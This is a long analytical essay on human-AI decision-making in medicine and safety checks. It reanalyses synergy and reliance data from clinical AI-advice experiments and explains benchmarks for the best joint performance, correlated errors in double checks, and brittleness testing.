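This also affects the pattern counts. About 1,500 readings were uncertain or unnoticed, more than half of all the cases in which the AI appears as "wrong". In some of the 954 apparent human corrections, the endoscopist must have had no wrong advice to resist.

### Did a strong AI stop people correcting it?

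Three of the seven data sets showed synergy. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than people alone and Human Correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's corrective intervention and so prevents synergy. If that were the explanation, people in the failed data sets should often have given up right answers in favour of wrong advice. Their counts allow a check:

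| Data set | Person / AI / pair | Right advice accepted | Right answer kept against wrong advice | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76 / 80 / 77% | 16% (46 of 284) | 91% (202 of 223) | no |
| ECG (heart traces) | 59 / 70 / 66% | 41% (71 of 173) | 86% (71 of 83) | no |
| Endoscopy (HP) | 73 / 83 / 78% | 37% (376 of 1,025) | 85% (410 of 485) | no |
| Endoscopy (IL), inflamed bowel | 78 / 81 / 80% | 34% (184 of 534) | 85% (336 of 397) | no |
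| Endoscopy (UCEIS), ulcerative colitis | 83 / 80 / 84% | 34% (174 of 519) | 78% (494 of 635) | yes |
| Endoscopy (Colorectal) | 77 / 73 / 80% | 77% (827 of 1,078) | 64% (954 of 1,494) | yes |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 / 78 / 88% | 81% (38 of 47) | 90% (45 of 50) | yes |

In all four data sets without synergy, people mostly kept their wrong answers when the AI's advice was right, and seldom gave up right answers when it was wrong. In HP, they rejected right advice 649 times and accepted it 376 times, but accepted wrong advice only 75 times and rejected it 410 times. This pattern is mainly under-reliance. In two of the three data sets with synergy, people accepted wrong advice more often than in any of the four without it.

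The "Human Correction" condition can fail because people rarely override a wrong AI, but also because they keep overriding a right one. The second cause is easy to miss given the condition's name, but it explains the failure here. If the HP doctors had never yielded to wrong advice, they would have gained 75 right answers and still been 213 short of the AI. Removing all over-reliance would not have closed the gap in MRI or ECG either. It would have in IL, but there the pair trailed the AI by only 21 decisions in 4,480, a gap too small to need explaining.

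A weaker version of the claim still holds. Campagner and colleagues also say that people failed to spot the AI's mistakes. They call these "broken leg" cases, after the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema but doesn't take into account that he has broken his leg. When the AI disagreed with them, the MRI radiologists kept 91% of their right answers and 84% of their wrong ones, so they overrode the AI almost as readily when it was right as when it was wrong.

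A stronger AI also makes synergy harder simply because it is right in more of the disagreements. The HP doctors handled disagreements better than the UCEIS doctors, accepting slightly more right advice and less wrong advice. Yet UCEIS showed synergy and HP didn't, because the AI was right in 68% of the disagreements in HP and only 45% of those in UCEIS. Doctors in both groups kept their own answer about 70% of the time, which works well only when they are usually the ones who are right. To match the AI, the HP doctors would have had to accept about 65% of its right advice without accepting any more of its wrong advice.

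Erosion may still happen over months of use, which these experiments could not detect. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, a 2026 review, reports that the rate at which endoscopists found adenomas without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used it routinely. This may reflect a loss of skill at finding growths, but it is little evidence of how doctors respond when an AI contradicts them.

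### What the experiments themselves may have contributed

All four failed data sets used simulated AI and a person-first protocol, in which the doctor commits to an answer before seeing the advice. Either feature could have made doctors stick to their first answers.

There is direct evidence about the protocol. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, ran the original MRI and ECG experiments and also tested an AI-first protocol, in which the advice appeared together with the case. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, put the results side by side:

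| Study | AI alone | Person-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% | 77% | 84% |
| ECG | 70% | 66% | 82% |

With equally accurate AI, synergy occurred under one protocol but not the other, so the AI's advantage alone can't have prevented it. The 2023 paper suggests that doctors who answer first become anchored to their answer. They might also overrate their own skill, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found can hinder appropriate reliance on AI.

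Both comparisons have flaws. In the ECG study, the experimenters randomly assigned 21 readers to the person-first protocol and 23 to the AI-first one. Even if the person-first readers had settled every disagreement correctly, they would have reached only 80%, because in the remaining cases both they and the AI were wrong. The AI-first readers scored 82%. Seeing the advice early may have made them look at the traces differently, or they may have been better readers to begin with. Nobody can check, because the AI-first readers gave no unaided answers.

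In the MRI study, explanations may have contributed to the poor results. Half the cases came with a heat map meant to show which regions mattered most to the AI. According to the 2023 paper, radiologists who answered first reached 84% to 85% without the map and 73% to 80% with it. The 77% in the later analyses is too low to be an average of the two halves, so those analyses may have selected the data differently. If the 84% to 85% is right, the person-first protocol also beat the AI when there was no map, though the study was too small to confirm differences between individual conditions.

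The ECG experimenters made the simulated AI's advice correct in each of the first five cases to avoid putting readers off. The AI was right in 14 of the 20 cases overall, so it was right in only 9 of the remaining 15. This drop in accuracy is a strange basis for learning when to believe the AI. Both data sets with a working AI (X-rays and Colorectal) showed synergy, compared with one of the five with a simulated AI. But the comparison is confounded, because the two working AIs were also no more accurate than the doctors on the scoring used, and the colorectal experiment used a different protocol.

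Campagner and colleagues describe all seven studies as person-first, but the colorectal endoscopists judged the videos without AI advice in one session and with it in another at least two weeks later, so they never revised a recorded answer. Some of their apparent changes of mind may be inconsistency between two viewings of the same video. That would help explain why, in 418 decisions, endoscopists changed an answer that had matched the AI's.

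Several totals in the data don't match the samples that Campagner and colleagues describe either:

- For the X-rays they mention 7 orthopaedists and 12 images, which makes 84 decisions, but the counts add up to 288. That fits the 16 orthopaedists and 18 images in the 2025 paper.
- Twelve radiologists with 120 scans each would make 1,440 MRI decisions, and the counts give 1,548.
- The 840 ECG decisions are exactly double what 21 readers and 20 cases should produce, probably because each reader had two chances to revise, one after the advice and one after an explanation.

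The totals for HP, IL and UCEIS look correct, because together they are exactly half the 27,930 judgements in the 2025 paper, as expected if doctors gave a first and a final answer to each case. The mismatches don't reverse any verdict by themselves, but they are a reason not to rely on the X-ray result, which is the largest gain of the seven and apparently comes from 16 people and 18 images.

### Appropriate reliance without synergy

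Designers often aim for "appropriate reliance", which means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Researchers commonly measure it with two ratios, which *Knowing About Knowing* sets out for cases where the person and the AI initially disagree:

- relative AI reliance = N(011) / (N(011) + N(010)), the share of right advice that the person accepts
- relative self-reliance = N(101) / (N(101) + N(100)), the share of wrong advice that the person rejects

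Campagner and colleagues count reliance as appropriate when both reliance ratios are above one half. Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction use the same four counts but pair them differently. The reliance ratios group decisions by whether the AI's advice was right, while the corrections group them by whose answer prevailed, so a person and an AI can pass one test and fail the other.

When the invented nurse from earlier disagreed with the AI, she accepted its advice 9 of the 15 times it was right and rejected it 6 of the 10 times it was wrong, so her reliance was appropriate. But she overrode the AI as often when it was right as when it was wrong, 6 times each. Human Correction requires more overrides of wrong advice than of right advice, so there was no synergy.

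The UCEIS doctors, by contrast, accepted just 34% of right advice, which fails the test for appropriate reliance, yet they achieved synergy because they were right in most of the disagreements. Campagner and colleagues prove that appropriate reliance and Beneficial Aversion together produce synergy only if a further condition holds. One such condition is that people give up right answers exactly as often as they keep wrong ones. Then N(101) > N(100) = N(010), which gives Human Correction, and the same step gives Algorithmic Correction.

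Simpler measures are less informative. One that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes is "switch fraction", the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. It was 30% in HP and 53% in Colorectal, but neither figure shows whether people were right to switch.

The general condition for synergy is an accounting identity that follows from subtraction, so no experiment could contradict it. Campagner and colleagues present the seven data sets as an empirical validation, but the data can only illustrate the condition. The condition also does not predict anything before a trial, because anyone with the data to count the patterns can calculate synergy directly.

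The patterns help locate a failure. A hospital can also do some planning if it has the nurse's and the AI's separate answers to the same cases. These answers show how many disagreements to expect and who will usually be right, and therefore how selective the nurse would have to be. To find out whether she will be that selective, the hospital needs data on the nurse and the AI deciding together.

### What a designer should change

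If people keep rejecting right advice (pattern 010), slowing them down is unlikely to help. Campagner and colleagues recommend "cognitive friction" against over-reliance, for example by making users answer before they see the advice, but users in all four failed data sets already did this. An AI-first protocol is the better option to try, and the ECG and MRI comparisons provide modest evidence for it. The 2023 paper still recommends that people answer first at the start of a project and for short periods afterwards, which would also supply the unaided answers needed to count patterns.

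Another option is to take the disagreement away from the person who has already answered. In a protocol that the 2025 paper calls "displacement", the AI's output goes unseen. If it matches the first doctor's answer, that answer stands, and if not, a second doctor decides without knowing what the others said. If everyone's errors are independent, and both doctors are right with probability H and the AI with probability A, the expected accuracy is:

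HA + (1 − H)AH + H(1 − A)H

The terms cover the cases where the first doctor and the AI are both right, where only the AI is right and the second doctor agrees with it, and where only the first doctor is right and the second agrees with her. With the MRI figures, H = 0.76 and A = 0.80, the terms add up to 0.87.

Cabitza and colleagues simulated the protocol by recombining answers that doctors had already given. It scored 87% in MRI, 89% in X-rays and 85% in endoscopy, better than the AI alone in all three. It scored only 63% in ECG, where unaided readers were right just 54% of the time, so a second reader was little help. In MRI, about a third of the cases would have needed a second reading. The simulation doesn't show that real second readers would do as well, since they might work differently if they knew they were only seeing a case because of a disagreement.

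Designers can also help people tell good advice from bad. Reverberi and colleagues found that endoscopists judged the AI's confidence by how steadily it displayed the same diagnosis. When it seemed very confident, it was right 91% of the time, and endoscopists who had disagreed with it adopted its answer in 89% of cases. When its confidence seemed very low, it was right 67% of the time, and they adopted its answer in 28% of cases. A simulated AI that shows only a label doesn't provide this cue. The results are promising evidence for showing people how reliable the AI is in each case, but everyone in the experiment saw the cues, so it couldn't measure how much they contributed.

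When people give up right answers for wrong advice (pattern 100), it makes more sense to add friction, have the AI withhold advice on cases where it is likely to be wrong, or train people on examples of its errors. Campagner and colleagues suggest all three, but their data sets don't test any of them against an alternative.

Adding explanations to fix this problem is risky. In both the MRI study and the ECG study, Cabitza and colleagues found that people who answered before seeing the AI's advice resisted wrong advice less often when it came with an explanation. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, describes an experiment in which explanations affected how often people accepted right advice but had no significant effect on how often they kept their own right answers. If a pair has this problem and the system shows explanations, a designer could start by testing the pair without them.

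Sometimes the person and the AI agree and the final answer still changes (patterns 110 and 001). Software can prevent this by reopening a case only after a disagreement. Based on the recorded counts, that would have given the HP pairs 49 more right answers and the colorectal pairs 72 fewer, so a designer should check the counts before locking agreed answers.

If the person and the AI are both wrong from the start (pattern 000), they have no disagreement to settle, so a better way of settling disagreements won't help. In HP, 363 decisions went wrong like this, nearly five times as many as went wrong because a doctor gave in to bad advice. Campagner and colleagues advise building an AI that makes different mistakes from people instead of one that imitates their reasoning.

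## The best result the pair could reach

With the AI's help, the hypothetical nurse from earlier judged 85 of 100 patients correctly, the same number the AI got right alone. A disappointing result like this has two possible causes. The pair may have been unable to do better because no clue available to the nurse showed who was right when she and the AI disagreed. In that case, the hospital needs a different AI or more information about its patients. The other possibility is that she had clues but failed to use them, and a better screen or better training might be enough to fix that.

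To interpret a pair's score, a tester has to know the best score the pair could have reached. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, calculate it as the score an ideal decision-maker would get with the same information as the real one.

### What an ideal decision-maker would score

The calculation needs a payoff and a set of signals. The payoff is the score for a decision once the truth is known, such as one point for each right answer, or a heavy penalty for a missed emergency. The signals are whatever is available at the time of the decision, which here means the case itself, the person's first answer and the AI's answer. Two scores follow:

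- The rational baseline, R₀, is the payoff from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is higher. It is the same as the score a pair has to beat to achieve synergy.
- The rational benchmark, R, is the payoff of someone who knows how often the person and the AI are each right for every combination of signals, and follows the better one each time.

The difference, Δ = R − R₀, is the most the pair could gain by choosing well between the two answers.

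Suppose that 10 of the 25 patients the nurse and the AI disagree about have chronic lung disease, which she understands better than the AI does:

| Disagreements | Patients | AI right | Nurse right | Better to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lung disease | 15 | 12 | 3 | AI |
| Chronic lung disease | 10 | 3 | 7 | nurse |

They were both right about 70 other patients. Always following the AI gives 70 + 15 = 85, so R₀ is 85. Following the AI only for patients without lung disease gives 70 + 12 + 7 = 89, so R is 89 and Δ is 4. With hindsight, someone could have picked the right side every time and reached 95, but she could not have used the signals to get the last six. If the AI had been right in 60% of both kinds of disagreement, R would also have been 85, and no new screen could have been expected to help.

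The benchmark covers only the choice between two answers that already exist. It doesn't measure any benefit from a nurse reaching a third answer, or from her looking at the patient differently because she saw the advice early, as some of the ECG readers in the last section may have done. A redesign that changes people's first answers also changes the benchmark.

### Splitting the shortfall

Guo and colleagues then ask how much of the shortfall comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much from following it in the wrong cases. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 15 of the 25 disagreements. The nurse followed it in 13, so she relied on it slightly too little.

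Now restrict the ideal decision-maker to 13 as well. The best use of those 13 is on patients without lung disease, where the AI is right 80% of the time. The expected number of right answers is 70 + 13 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 + 7 = 87.8. Call this score Rᵐ, and call the nurse's actual score, 85, B. Then:

- reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/Δ = (89 − 87.8)/4 = 0.3
- discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/Δ = (87.8 − 85)/4 = 0.7

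So 30% of her shortfall came from following the AI too rarely, and 70% came from not telling the two kinds of patient apart. A note on the screen that the AI is weak on lung disease would therefore address more of the shortfall than urging her to trust the AI more.

In this method, "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" describe how often a person follows the AI overall, not whether she was right to follow it in a particular case. Both losses are divided by Δ, so they become unstable when Δ is close to zero. A tester should therefore report them in points too.

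### The same disappointment from different causes

Guo and colleagues found both causes when they reanalysed earlier experiments. In one of them, Lai and Tan had asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with several kinds of AI help. The AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from the people's answers, so the experiment could hardly have produced synergy, however well people used the advice.

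Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, gave people law-school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as they were. The pairs achieved synergy in every condition but captured only a small part of the available gain. The original team suspected that explanations had made people follow the AI too much. People did follow it more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance far less than following it on the wrong questions did.

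The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is unique, as with written questions, because nobody can observe how often the AI is right on a given kind of case. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two bounds. The upper bound assumes the ideal decision-maker knew the recorded outcomes, which would give 95 for the nurse's patients. The lower bound comes from grouping similar cases and testing the resulting rule on cases held back from the calculation. That would give about 89 if the groups happened to separate the patients with lung disease. Their main results use the upper bound, which exaggerates the room for improvement, but they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions.

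A newer data set has both problems. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini to questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception. On the test questions, the AI scored 68.9% and the people's majority answer scored 49.9%. The AI was wrong and the people were right on 8.9% of items, so always choosing correctly between the two answers would have scored about 78%. The researchers' best method, which used each side's confidence to decide which questions to send to the people, scored 69.3%.

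A better method might not have recovered the other 8.5 points. Some of the people's right answers were probably lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. The AI's confidence was also similar whether it was right or wrong, and on the deception tasks it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. An ideal decision-maker with only these confidence ratings might have done little better than the researchers did. The pair would have needed another signal to gain more. The participants were not experts, and the study was far too small to confirm a gain of 0.4 points.

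### Estimating the gain from existing records

A hospital can estimate some of this before anyone uses the AI. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define the agent-complementary information value (ACIV) of a signal V, given someone's decisions D:

ACIV(V; D) = R(D and V) − R(D)

R(D) is the best payoff an ideal decision-maker could get from knowing only the past decisions, D, and R(D and V) is the best payoff from knowing the signal, V, as well. If V is the AI's output and D is the nurses' decisions, ACIV measures what the AI could add to the nurses' judgement. If the two are swapped, it measures what the nurses could add to the AI's judgement.

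The hospital needs past cases with known outcomes, the decisions nurses made without the AI, and the AI's output on the same cases. It then fits two statistical models, one that predicts the outcome from the nurses' decisions alone and another that also uses the AI's output. For each case, it works out the best action under each model's prediction and scores both actions against what happened. The average difference between the scores estimates how much the AI's output could improve on the nurses' decisions alone. The hospital has to test the models on cases it did not use to fit them, or noise in the data will make the AI's output look more useful than it is.

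Suppose nurses did not call for help for 1,000 patients, and 80 of them deteriorated. If a call gains 9 units when the patient deteriorates and loses 1 unit otherwise, it is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 10%. These patients' risk is 8%, so the best policy is not to call. Now suppose the AI flags 200 of them, of whom 40 deteriorated. The flagged patients' risk is 20%, so calling for them is worthwhile, and the gain is 40 × 9 − 160 × 1 = 200 units. If only 18 of the 200 had deteriorated, their risk would still be above average, at 9%, but the best policy would still be not to call, so the flag would have no value for these patients.

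In a demonstration with chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues compared radiologists' written reports with five AI models, using blood tests as the ground truth. Each model added information to the reports, and vice versa. The researchers did not need to run a trial of radiologists working with the models to find this out.

Hospital records can mislead in at least two ways. If a record shows only whether a nurse called, it leaves out her doubts, so the estimate may count information she already had as the AI's contribution. Her notes, or a risk estimate in her own words, would reduce this problem. Also, if a call led to treatment that prevented the deterioration, the record makes a good call look unnecessary.

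#### Available information and used information

ACIV doesn't necessarily predict how much people will actually gain. Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two AIs. The AIs were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. Its ACIV was 4.6 points, compared with 2.0 for the other AI.

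The AI with more to add reduced people's errors by 6.24 points and the other by 5.96, a small difference with overlapping intervals. The first AI did better only with a new kind of explanation, which highlighted the features where the AI had something to add. With this explanation, the reductions were 6.94 and 5.31 points. Without it, they were about 5.9 and 6.3, though the 6.3 is inferred from the overall averages and assumes groups of similar size. More complementary information therefore did not by itself help people more. ACIV is useful for ruling out an AI that has nothing to add, but a high value shows only that the AI could help.

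The deepfake example is similar. An AI's predictions carried about 65% of the available information on whether a video was fake, and people's own judgements carried about 15%. The decisions people made with the AI's help carried only about 30%.

### When both miss the same hazard

Many safety arrangements use the person and the AI as a double check, and act if either raises a flag. The benefit then depends on how often both miss the same hazard. If the person misses a share h of hazards and the AI a share a, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

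P(both miss) = ha + ρ√(h(1 − h) × a(1 − a))

Suppose the person misses 10% of cases and the AI misses 20%. If their misses are independent, the correlation between them, ρ, is zero, and the share that both miss is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. If ρ is 0.3, that share rises to 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 5.6%, nearly three times as many. With these miss rates, ρ can't exceed about 0.67. At that point the AI misses everything the person misses, so it adds nothing.

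The person's and the AI's misses are likely to be somewhat correlated even if neither influences the other, because some hazards are harder for both to see. Suppose the person misses 2% of the easy hazards and 18% of the hard ones, the AI misses 5% and 35%, and half of all hazards are hard. Overall, the person still misses 10% and the AI 20%, but 3.2% of hazards are missed by both, compared with 2% if their misses were independent. They may also have learned from the same material. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgements can share literature, data sets and conventional assumptions.

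A rough calculation from Xu and colleagues' figures suggests that the example correlation of 0.3 is plausible, although the figures come from test questions and not physical hazards. If the errors of the people and the AI had been independent, people would have been right on about 15.5% of items while the AI was wrong. The actual share was 8.9%, which implies a correlation of about 0.29 if all the percentages refer to the same items.

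#### False alarms and ignored flags

Acting on either flag also increases false alarms. Suppose there are 1,000 situations, 20 of them hazardous, and the person wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones and the AI 10%. The person alone finds 18 hazards and raises 49 false alarms. If their errors are independent, the two together find 19.6 hazards on average and raise 142 false alarms, about 58 extra false alarms for each extra hazard found. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, for both misses and false alarms, they find 18.9 hazards and raise 123 false alarms, about 84 extra for each extra hazard. That many false alarms might be acceptable when the hazard is an explosion, but not when it is a minor spill.

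The formula also assumes that someone acts on every flag. If the person acts on only half of the AI's correct flags for hazards she missed, the share that gets through rises from 5.6% to 7.8%. Even half may be optimistic. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large trial of a tool that recommended programmes for job seekers, in which caseworkers mostly ignored the recommendations. It also cites an evaluation of the widely used Epic sepsis model, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. Few staff could keep taking every alert seriously at that rate.

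People may also look less carefully once they know the AI is checking. If the person's and the AI's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the benefit disappears when the person's own miss rate rises from 10% to about 25%, even if she acts on every flag. If their errors are independent, her miss rate would have to reach 50% before the benefit disappeared.

### Should an AI agent be judged as a second check?

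*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses the idea of redundancy to criticise a test called LabSafety Bench. Its creators concluded that current AI models were unsafe for laboratories, partly because none passed 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour replies that people miss hazards too, especially when tired, so an imperfect AI that checks their work can still make the laboratory safer.

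The supporting table multiplies the miss rates. A person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 70% together miss 20% × 30% = 6%. A tired person who finds only half misses 15% with the same AI. This assumes independence, although Radpour's text acknowledges that errors can be correlated and that people may not act on the AI's warnings. Redoing the sums with a correlation of 0.3 gives:

| Person / AI | Missed by person alone | Missed by both, independent | Missed by both, correlation 0.3 | Same, half the flags acted on |
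|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 70% | 20% | 6% | 11.5% | 15.7% |
| 50% / 70% | 50% | 15% | 21.9% | 35.9% |

The AI still helps in every column, so Radpour is right that a pass mark for the AI alone can't show whether the laboratory is safer with it. But in the first row, the gain shrinks from 14 points to about 4. The gain for the tired person is also doubtful, because someone too tired to notice a hazard may be too tired to deal with a warning.

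Radpour treats false alarms as "operational friction" and missed hazards as catastrophes. That ranking is reasonable for a single event, but frequent false alarms are one reason people stop acting on true ones. The argument also applies only when the AI checks a person's work. LabSafety Bench expresses especially strong concern about AI that designs or runs experiments, which can introduce hazards itself by proposing a dangerous procedure. Radpour does call for tests that measure joint detection, error correlation and whether people act on warnings, and those measurements would settle the dispute better than the table does.

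### No rule is safe without joint data

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no rule for combining the two judgements, such as averaging them or following whoever is more confident, is safe in all circumstances. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a sensible rule as a substitute for measuring correlations.

The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions, where each party gives a probability, a rule turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no, and the score is the share of right answers. It applies when both parties are calibrated, meaning, for example, that the answer is yes in exactly 70% of the cases to which a party gives 70%. According to the theorem, a rule that never does worse than the less accurate party, whatever the cases are like, must essentially always follow the same party. Any rule that combines the two parties' judgments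 will therefore do worse than both on some sets of cases.

Adapting their proof to 76 invented patients shows how this can happen:

| Patients | Condition | Nurse's estimate of risk | AI's estimate of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | deteriorate | 70% | 20% |
| 3 | stay well | 70% | 0% |
| 28 | stay well | 0% | 20% |
| 7 | deteriorate | 20% | 70% |
| 3 | stay well | 0% | 70% |
| 28 | stay well | 20% | 0% |

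The nurse and the AI are both calibrated. The nurse gives 70% to ten patients, of whom seven deteriorate, and 20% to 35 patients, of whom seven deteriorate. The same is true of the AI. Each alone is right about 66 patients. When one says 70% and the other says 20%, averaging gives 45% and taking the more confident answer gives 20%, so both rules predict that the patient will stay well. But all 14 of these patients deteriorate. Both rules are right about only 62 patients, fewer than the nurse or the AI alone.

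A hospital with records of both sets of estimates could see that this particular disagreement always means trouble, and get all 76 right. Peng and colleagues conclude that a successful combination needs either independent judgements, which nobody can guarantee for a person and an AI, or data on how the two behave together. The one exception is when a calibrated party is completely certain, not just 95% sure. It is then safe to follow that party, so a person could leave everything to the AI except obvious errors.

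The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. It also depends on how answers are scored. If the parties give probabilities and the score is the squared error, averaging never does worse than the less accurate party. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two possible answers, or when a hospital can rule out some kinds of cases in advance.

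### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Joint data on forecasts and outcomes can be scarce, as when a scientist asks a language model which experiments will succeed. The forecasts are easy to get, but checking them means running the experiments. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a decision-maker who knows how the AI's forecasts relate to her own but not how well they predict the outcome. She wants a rule guaranteed to beat her own judgement, so her goal is augmentation rather than synergy.

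If she knew exactly how good the AI was, she would gain from any new information it had. Without that knowledge, she can still be sure of a gain if the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum relation to the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with hers. When errors are positively correlated, their main model guarantees a gain only if:

γ < δ × n

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance (a measure of how far two quantities vary together) between her errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and n is the share of the variation in her own forecasts that is noise. If δ is 0.5 and n is 0.2, γ has to be below 0.1. She can tolerate less shared error when her own forecasts are better. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related result, that synergy is possible over a narrower range of AI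 ability when the person's and the AI's information overlaps more.

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human and language-model errors. It was 0.216 for predicted results of social science experiments and 0.963 for forecasts of events. The second figure shouldn't go into the formula for missed hazards, since two forecasters' errors can be correlated just because they are predicting the same uncertain events. If both say 50% to every yes-or-no question, for example, their errors are perfectly correlated even if neither copied the other. Various instructions to the model, such as to consider what others might have overlooked, mostly left the correlation positive. Asking it to argue a contrarian view made the correlation negative for the social science experiments, and combining its forecasts with the human ones then reduced squared error by about 6%.

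### Is an ideal decision-maker an unfair standard?

Guo and colleagues say their method doesn't assume that people are rational. A nurse can't calculate probabilities for every combination of signals in the middle of a shift, but comparing her with someone who can shows the most a redesign could gain, given the answers and information the pair already has. If the benchmark is barely above the baseline, the hospital can stop adjusting the screen and look for a better AI or new information. If it is far above, the hospital can use the loss split to help decide where to start.

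This answers the charge of unfairness well, but the limit may be too high to be useful. It assumes an ideal decision-maker who knows how often the AI is right in every kind of case. Byun and Wilder show that without this knowledge, even a perfectly rational person may have no safe way to use good advice. Part of what the method counts as the nurse's discrimination loss may therefore come from the hospital's failure to tell her where the AI is weak.

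A tester could therefore add a more modest comparison by choosing a rule that staff could remember on one set of cases and scoring it on another. For the invented nurse, "follow the AI unless the patient has chronic lung disease" would reach the full 89. If no rule that simple comes close to the benchmark on real cases, the hospital has less reason to expect training to bring the pair close to it.

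## How joint performance changes when the AI is wrong

The scores discussed so far average over all of a pair's cases, and a good average can hide cases where the AI makes the person perform much worse. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021) asked 50 general practitioners (GPs) to diagnose ten skin lesions from pictures and patient details, first alone and then with advice from a fictitious AI. The advice was right for eight lesions, but it labelled one harmless lesion malignant and one malignant lesion harmless.

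| Lesions | Number | Right diagnosis before advice | Right diagnosis after advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday cases, AI right | 5 | 73.6% | 86.8% | +13.2 points |
| Uncertain cases, AI right | 3 | 37.5% | 54% | +16.5 points |
| AI wrong | 2 | 46% | 22% | −24 points |
| All ten, weighted average | 10 | 57% | 64% | +7 points |

On average, the GPs did better with the AI than without it, which counts as augmentation. But when the AI was wrong, they gave less than half as many correct diagnoses as before. They also chose the right next step, such as making an urgent referral, only 25% of the time, down from 54%.

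A sharp drop in joint performance when the AI is wrong is an example of brittleness. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) defines brittleness as a rapid fall or collapse in performance when events push a system past the limits of what it can handle. For a person working with an AI, those events include unusually hard cases and wrong advice. Woods calls the opposite quality "graceful extensibility", the ability to extend those limits when something unexpected happens. Every system has limits because its resources are finite, so a tester needs to know how a pair performs near its limits as well as in ordinary cases.

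The GPs committed to a diagnosis before they saw the advice, which should have protected them. In the four data sets without synergy discussed earlier, doctors who also answered first kept 85% to 91% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, while the GPs gave up at least half of theirs. The GPs may have been less sure of themselves, since they were generalists, three quarters of them had under five years' experience, and they rated their confidence in dermatology at about 51 out of 100. GPs who regularly used a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin, resisted wrong advice better. But only about five GPs resisted it well enough to count as "resilient" in their diagnoses, and the researchers compared many characteristics, so that difference could be due to chance.

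The experiment also calls for caution because it had only two lesions with wrong advice, and the GPs knew they were in a simulation with no patients at stake. Three of the nine authors worked for Skin Analytics, a company that develops AI for detecting skin cancer, but this result is unlikely to serve its commercial interests.

### Plotting performance against challenge

To find out when a metal bar will break, engineers put it under increasing loads and plot how far it stretches. At first it stretches in proportion to the load, and then it gives way. They would learn very little from the average stretch over all the loads.

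Researchers in cognitive systems engineering applied this idea to people and machines working together. Their "extensibility plots" show joint performance against the demands of the work. In 2020, Dane Morey and colleagues at Ohio State University proposed a way to analyse these plots to predict how a pair would handle untested demands. Their laboratory has since developed the idea into Joint Activity Testing, which evaluates the joint system as the challenge to it increases (Morey and Rayo, *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*).

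In outline, a tester would:

1. Decide what makes a case challenging, and collect cases that run from easy to very hard, including some on which the AI does well, some middling and some badly.
2. Have people work through the cases with each design under consideration, and without any AI.
3. Score each level of challenge separately, for speed as well as accuracy if both matter.
4. Plot the scores against challenge, with one line per design, and look for places where a line drops sharply or falls below the line for unaided people.

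Here are invented results for two designs of an early-warning display, as percentages of right decisions:

| Challenge | Nurse alone | With design A | With design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 80 | 95 | 84 |
| 2 | 78 | 93 | 82 |
| 3 | 75 | 90 | 80 |
| 4 | 72 | 82 | 78 |
| 5 (hardest) | 70 | 40 | 76 |
| Average | 75 | 80 | 80 |

The two designs have the same average performance, five points above the nurse's own. Design A is better for most cases, but on the hardest cases the nurse would do far better with no AI at all. Design B helps less than Design A on most cases, but it helps on all of them, including the hardest.

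#### How far can a tester extrapolate?

Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, which presents the method to industry, claims that the method enables predictions beyond the test conditions and can identify brittleness in rare but critical scenarios. However, extrapolation tends to miss brittleness. If the tester in the example had stopped at level 4, design A would have averaged 90 and design B 81. A straight line through design A's first four scores predicts about 80 at level 5, twice the true figure. A careful tester would take the growing drops between levels (2 points, then 3, then 8) as a warning, but couldn't tell from them how large the next drop would be.

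Difficulty rankings are also hard to extrapolate because they have no fixed unit. If a tester ranks some patients from 1 to 5 for difficulty, nobody can say exactly what a 6 would be, whereas twice the load on a metal bar has a clear meaning because load is measured in newtons. Extrapolation is therefore safer for choosing which cases to test next than for replacing those tests.

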